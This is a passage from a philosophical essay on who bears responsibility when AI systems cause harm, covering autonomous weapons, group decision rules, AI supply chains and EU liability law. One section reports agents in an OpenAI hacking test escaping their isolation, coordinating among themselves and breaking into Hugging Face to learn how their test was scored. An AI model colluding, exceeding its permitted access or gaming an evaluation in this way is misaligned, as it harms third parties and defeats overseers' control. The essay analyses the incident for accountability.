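Taylor later became more sceptical. In a 2024 article about AI in general, he examined whether existing philosophical models of collective responsibility could be used to identify someone responsible when no individual is. He concluded that they would be of limited use, because some do not apply to these cases and others may allow us to identify a responsible group without removing the problems of having no responsible individual.

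Both problems could easily arise with Sparrow's bomber. A model based on shared aims does not fit, since nobody aimed at the massacre. Neither does May's idea that people can share responsibility for failing to organise, because the army was already organised. Treating the army as a group agent fits best. Each member controlled one part of what happened, while the army controlled most of it. The army could have bought a different aircraft, demanded more tests, kept the weapon away from places where soldiers might surrender, or insisted on a way to call it back. If any of these precautions was reasonable and the army's procedures never led anyone to consider it, the army may be at fault even if each of its members did their job well.

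But if the army took every reasonable precaution, it has the same excuse as the officer. It did not choose the massacre and could not have predicted it. Treating the army as an agent therefore helps when control was spread among its members, which is the problem of many hands, but not when they lacked enough control even collectively. And even if the army is to blame, a court may have no individual to try.

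Wood (2024) replied to Taylor that philosophers should keep in mind how armies really work. He argues that however autonomous a weapon is supposed to be, one or more people will almost always be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deciding to deploy it and for everything that follows.

Wood is surely right about the decision. An army that could not say who had ordered a bomber into the air would have a serious problem with or without AI. But Sparrow disputes whether that person is also to blame for everything the bomber then does. A commander is responsible for sending a platoon into a village, but if a soldier there murders a prisoner against orders, the commander is to blame only if he encouraged it, ignored warnings or failed to keep discipline. If the weapon is more like an artillery shell than a soldier, Wood's conclusion follows easily.

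Most of the weapons Oimann describes are closer to the shell. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets and artillery fire. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can target people, but only in a defined zone on the border with the North. The Kargu-2 drone is more worrying because it uses machine learning to classify what it sees. Oimann cites a UN report that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to its operator, while Miller states more firmly that it attacked without human intervention. But even if Miller is right, the drone did not weigh the burden of guarding prisoners and decide to kill them. Whoever launched it knew, or should have known, that it could not reliably recognise a surrender. For weapons like this, Wood's reply is stronger than any theory of group agency.

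### What the dead are owed, and what deters

Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible because killing people when nobody answers for the decision disrespects them, and because war crimes go unpunished if nobody can be prosecuted.

A state can do a good deal about the disrespect by investigating, publishing what it finds, apologising and paying compensation. Smith notes an argument that atonement for wartime wrongs has to be collective anyway, since individual soldiers cannot apologise and make amends to each victim. A state will also still exist decades later, when the soldiers involved may be dead.

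An apology may seem empty if the state did nothing wrong. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* raises the question of whether people can take responsibility for harm by an AI system simply by performing a speech act. A minister can promise to pay compensation and answer the relatives' questions, and the promise creates real duties. But he cannot make himself or his government blameworthy by announcing it, any more than an innocent man becomes guilty by confessing. The relatives could therefore get an explanation and compensation, but those who want the guilty person named would not get that, because there may be no such person.

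The state would also need to know why the weapon attacked. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* discusses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record an AI system's sensor readings and internal states, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. With a good record, investigators could perhaps tell the relatives that the bomber had classified the soldiers as a threat, or that it had recognised their surrender and attacked anyway. A court might learn less from a human pilot who lied. But the explanation would not satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to leave the decision to a machine at all, because a machine would still have made it.

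Deterrence is easier in one respect, because a penalty can change behaviour whether or not anyone deserves blame. If a manufacturer must pay for every unlawful killing, it has a reason to make a safer weapon. A government can also withdraw the manufacturer's licence or stop buying from it. But somebody has to impose the penalty. A government that wants the weapon may protect the company that makes it, and a powerful state may refuse to pay. If it does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, and the minister who approved the weapon may have left office.

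Blaming the state could also make commanders less careful. Peter Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that as these systems become less predictable, commanders feel less responsible for what the systems do. A commander who expects the defence ministry to take the blame might feel even less responsible. This is a good reason to combine penalties on the organisation with career penalties for individuals, as Smith suggests, so long as those individuals could have acted differently.

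### Can an army be punished if a machine cannot?

Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine unless it can suffer in a way that other people take seriously. This requirement is also hard for an army or a company to meet, since a company, for example, feels no pain when it pays a fine.

One response is that a company suffers through its members. Miller points out that a corporation, unlike a robot, consists partly of people, whose actions make up the corporation's own. But then the people who suffer are employees and shareholders, many of whom may be innocent. Their suffering does not show that the company has been punished for its own fault, just as the distress of an owner who was fond of a robot would not make the robot's punishment real.

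Another response is to drop the requirement that an offender be able to suffer. Punishment might only need to condemn the offender and make it change. A company can understand condemnation in the sense that its procedures can take it into account, and it can respond by dismissing managers and rewriting its rules. But if suffering is not necessary, critics of autonomous weapons can no longer argue that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. The remaining question is whether a machine can understand why people condemn what it did and change for that reason.

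### Machines that could answer for themselves

List thinks a machine could in principle be fit to be held responsible. He sees a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If a well-designed company can make moral judgements, know what it needs to know and control its choices, he sees no reason why an electronic system couldn't. He therefore applies the rule he proposed for powerful organisations to AI. Under this rule, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for them. Insurance or other assets should back that responsibility so that victims get paid.

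Engineers could try to build such a system by programming moral rules into it or training it on many examples of good decisions. Explicit rules are easier to check in advance, but moral philosophers have never managed to write down a complete set, and training may capture human judgement better. Where neither method works well enough, List suggests holding owners and operators strictly liable, so that no one can escape liability because "the algorithm did it". He leaves open whether society should allow such systems in high-stakes settings at all.

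List's proposal also avoids an awkward step in Sparrow's argument. Sparrow thought that a machine fit for punishment would be a moral person, so sending it to die in battle would be no better than sending a human. List separates responsibility from consciousness, so a weapon could be answerable for its choices without having a life that matters morally. There would still be a reason to send it instead of a soldier.

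Miller denies that any AI system could meet List's conditions. In his view, moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones, so a machine can only follow physical substitutes for them. His example is a rule to shoot only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. The example works against crude systems, but the general argument is less convincing. Human soldiers also recognise surrender from physical signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, so Miller needs to show that no machine could ever learn to do what soldiers do after seeing those signs.

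Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä reject the parallel in a 2019 article, which List cites as an argument against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents. Their objection to holding robots responsible is that even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires would have got its values from its designers, which makes it like a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated. This is a serious objection to holding a weapon responsible when an army has designed it to pursue the army's aims. It seems less serious for the army itself, whose members can question its aims and sometimes change them. But people also get many of their values from parents and teachers, so the objection needs a clear account of when such influence removes responsibility.

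Until somebody settles this argument, the reply to the case against autonomous weapons depends mostly on List's fallback, in which a government accepts liability before it deploys a weapon. This gives victims someone to claim against. It also avoids Sparrow's worry about scapegoating the officer, provided the government pays and does not pass the penalty down to him.

### What the law of war covers

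States disagree about whether autonomous weapons require new law. Oimann reports that the United States, Russia and Israel consider the existing law of war sufficient, while other countries and campaigners want a complete ban. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Existing law already forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered, whatever weapon an army uses, but it is much less clear that anyone could be convicted under it when a weapon kills them by itself.

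The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and prosecutors usually have to prove intent and knowledge. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, but that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. As Miller points out, a machine without intentions cannot commit one. An officer who knowingly sent out a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians might still be personally guilty of an unlawful attack. An officer who was only careless would be harder to convict.

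Companies that develop autonomous weapons pose a further difficulty. Stamp (2021), in *Assessments of liability for violations of international law involving lethal autonomous weapons*, argues that technology companies now develop such weapons, and that lawyers should consider the companies' possible role in international crimes as well as that of individual combatants. A company's choice of training data may do more to cause an unlawful killing than anything a soldier does when the weapon is used. Yet the International Criminal Court could not try the company, only its staff, who may each have made a small decision that looked reasonable.

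The law is closer to collective responsibility for states. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and if it violates the protocol it must pay compensation where the case demands. This is vicarious liability, which does not depend on finding a guilty soldier. But the victims of a mistaken attack can rarely enforce it themselves. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a person wrongly targeted by the weapon has "no real legal recourse".

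## Who is to blame when a harm runs through labs, teams and suppliers?

Nadia, Omar and Kate review new models at an AI company, and a model needs two of their three votes to be released. All three vote to release a model that later hurts people. Each can truthfully say that changing their own vote would have made no difference, because the release would still have passed 2–1.

Now suppose Kate votes no. The release passes 2–1, and it would have failed if either Nadia or Omar had also voted no. If people are responsible only when they could have prevented the harm by voting differently, Nadia and Omar are responsible for the harm when the vote is 2–1, but nobody is when it is unanimous. It is hard to believe that Kate's extra yes could excuse the other two.

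A responsibility void is an outcome of a group decision for which no single member counts as responsible. Whether the unanimous vote produces one depends on the test for contribution. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, uses the test that List suggested for large boards, under which a vote contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough to produce the outcome. Nadia's and Omar's votes are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The same is true of every other pair, so all three reviewers contributed to the release.

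Contributing is only one of their three conditions for responsibility. The person must also be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, and must have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking his life is not responsible for it. Nadia could easily have voted no, which would not have stopped the release but would have kept her from contributing to it.

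*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a much stricter test, under which people are responsible only if they had an option that would have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. If the reviewers vote simultaneously, none of them has such an option, because the other two can always outvote them.

| Vote | Would switching this vote have stopped the release? | Could this reviewer have been certain of stopping it? | Was this vote needed in some winning pair? |
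|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Nobody's | Nobody | All three |
| 2–1 | Both yes-voters' | Nobody | Both yes-voters' |

### Voting in order

The company could instead ask the reviewers to vote one after another, each knowing the earlier votes. If Nadia votes yes and Omar votes no, Kate knows that the decision is hers, and she is responsible if she votes yes. But if Nadia and Omar both vote yes, the result is settled before Kate's turn, and there is still no reviewer who could have been sure of stopping it.

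Jiang and Naumov then ask who could have made sure that somebody would be responsible. Omar could have, because if he had voted no, the decision would have been Kate's. Nadia could have too, because if she had voted no, either Omar or Kate could have stopped the release by also voting no. Nadia and Omar are therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the release, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

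They prove that if everyone acts once and in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at some level, either for the harm itself or for a gap in responsibility. With many people, finding that person may take many levels, and it is doubtful that being responsible for a gap in the responsibility for a gap is still a reason for blame. Their everyday example is more persuasive. A conference assigns a paper to a reviewer, who is responsible if it goes unread. If nobody was assigned, the person who should have assigned someone is responsible for that. Similarly, if an AI company never told anyone to test a model's safeguards, somebody there is probably responsible for not assigning the task.

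Having people decide in order does not always settle who is to blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of US states where a prisoner facing execution gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, it can say the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say he had no power to overrule the board.

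An AI company would have this problem if it could stop a release only when both its safety team and its chief executive objected. The safety team might stay silent because it expects the chief executive to go ahead regardless. But if the team objected, the decision would be the chief executive's alone, so the team has a reason to object even when it expects to lose. If either could veto the release, both would be responsible for letting it through, although Jiang and Naumov warn that people in this position tend to blame each other.

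Braham and van Hees show that unless one person can dictate the result, a procedure that avoids voids by always leaving someone responsible must sometimes make different people responsible for different features of the result. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally between a male theorist, a female theorist and a male econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the male theorist. The member who voted for the woman is responsible for the department hiring a theorist, but not for it hiring a man. Similarly, one team at an AI company might be responsible for a model's skill at hacking and another for the weak barriers around it, while only their managers could have seen how dangerous the combination was.

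These results address the problem of many hands but don't cover the unpredictability of machines. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) assume that everyone knows what each combination of choices would lead to and is unsure only about what the others will choose. The reviewers' votes may have been reasonable given what they knew about the model, but no voting test can settle whether they were.

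### Supply chains

Nadia, Omar and Kate at least know who else is voting, but companies that build an AI product together may know much less about each other. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described this problem in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), which covers systems that depend on several companies linked by data flows.

Suppose a clinic uses an app to decide which patients to see first. A small firm built the app on a language model that an AI lab trained and a cloud company hosts.

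| | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | How the model is trained and updated | That a clinic relies on it |
| Cloud company | Whether the service runs | What the app is for |
| App maker | The model's instructions and the app's testing | What the model learned from |
| Clinic | When staff follow the app's advice | How anyone tested the app or the model |

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for how far a company can see along the chain. A lab that offers its model as an online service keeps a good deal of control over it. The lab can change the model overnight, and the app maker may find out only when the app starts giving different advice. This complicates Matthias's picture, in which control passes from the maker to the operator along with the manual.

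Some of the information sharing along the chain has improved since 2023. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do. This should help the app maker, but it gives the lab no information about what the clinic is doing. Meanwhile, AI agents can now act on other companies' computers, so a victim may have had no dealings with anyone in the chain.

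By the test that Braham and van Hees use, almost everyone in the chain may have contributed to a patient's injury, perhaps even the cloud company's electricity supplier. But contributing is not enough for blame, as a puzzle they mention from the philosopher Helen Beebee shows. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plant and forgets, his failure helps to kill it, but by the same reasoning so does the Queen of England's. The man is to blame because he promised. It is therefore important to settle in advance who in a supply chain must check what. If the lab and the app maker each assume that the other has tested the model on medical questions, it may not have been tested on them at all.

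### Too few people to blame, or too many?

Joan Llorca Albareda argued in 2025 that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to older problems. Depending on how we understand the agency of AI systems, either the gap is the problem of many hands, or we have to stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that collectives can be responsible. This fits the clinic well, since most of what went wrong there could be traced to people who each controlled or knew part of the system.

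Collective responsibility fits less well if Matthias's elevator has a single programmer, because treating her as a collective would not give her more control. Llorca Albareda may still be right about most real cases, since hardly anyone builds a powerful AI system alone.

Maximilian Kiener argued in 2024 that numerous people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, and that the challenge is how to deal with so many of them in practice. His disagreement with those who see a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, is partly about which test to use. If responsibility requires being able to prevent the harm alone, often nobody in a long supply chain is responsible, but dozens of people may be if it is enough to have contributed when they could reasonably have avoided doing so.

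But blame also depends on what people did. If the lab ignored reports of bad medical advice, the app maker skipped its tests and the clinic told nurses not to question the app, Kiener is clearly right. If all of them were careful, contributing to the harm doesn't make them blameworthy.

Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein, writing in 2025 about organisations that use language models, take a position between the two. They think these models make the problem of many hands worse, which is close to Llorca Albareda's diagnosis. They propose examining the many agents involved, the levels of the organisation they work at and how they interact. This could easily reveal the abundance that Kiener expects.

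If blame were divided among everyone who contributed to a harm, people would want to know how much each person contributed. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) derives a measure of this. It would be more useful for dividing a bill than for dividing blame, because someone who contributed a little on purpose may be more to blame than someone who contributed a lot by accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

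In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but went ahead anyway. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster,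 points out that the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

The case looks a little like Sparrow's bomber, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But the comparison depends on the claim that nobody could have expected the attack, which California disputes. The California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit in November alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

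He also calls it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and says it is one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The number matters only if some of those incidents were similar and happened earlier, so that people at OpenAI had been warned. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, but they were outside the scope of its investigation.

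No one person decides a company's internal culture. If the allegation is true, the fault may lie in the company's decision structure, as French understood it, and need not extend to every employee. But Bonta went further at a press conference, saying that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Holding those people responsible would require separate evidence about them.

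According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A judge could order both without deciding which engineer or manager was at fault.

OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. It also says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The second point may help OpenAI if the problem is so hard that even a careful company could not have prevented the attack. But if every major lab has identified the problem, it is also harder to call the attack unforeseeable. If other labs took the same risks and, like Feinberg's lucky drivers, happened to cause no harm, that would not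 excuse OpenAI.

Blame within OpenAI would depend on facts about its staff, but METR studied the agents, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside METR's scope. METR's timeline still suggests where to look. The agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July, and the attack started on 11 July. Any team assigned to watch them had more than two days to notice that they were no longer isolated. If no team had that job, the obvious person to question is whoever should have assigned it.

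The people who designed the barriers between the agents might be to blame for weak barriers, but not for a decision to run the test without enough monitoring. Engineers who knew about the lack of monitoring and could have organised to fix it would have what May calls shared responsibility. The test's developers also contributed by including impossible tasks, but METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a task can be solved. The developers could hardly have expected an impossible task to lead to an attack on another company.

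The agents had an organisation of their own. METR estimates that one of them gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others passed work on, and the agents developed conventions for vetoing or stopping one another's plans. This is a rudimentary version of French's decision structure, and it makes Llorca Albareda's talk of collectives less far-fetched. But the agents' ability to coordinate doesn't show that they can make moral judgements and act on them.

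### Making someone pay

The EU has a way to compensate some victims without settling who is to blame. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

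If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a patient is injured by a defect in a clinic's app that came from the language model. The patient could sue the app maker, the lab that developed the model, or both. If the app maker has gone bankrupt, the lab may have to pay everything. If the app maker pays, it can try to recover some of the money from the lab, but the patient does not have to wait for them to settle that dispute.

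The directive also covers Matthias's learning machines. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply because the product changed itself. But manufacturers can still use a version of his argument as a defence. They can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

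In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output and let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Product Liability Directive leaves out quite a few victims because it covers only individuals, and only for death, injury and certain damage to property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, nor could someone whose only harm was losing money on an AI system's bad financial advice. Both would have to rely on contracts or national law, and might well have to prove that somebody was at fault.
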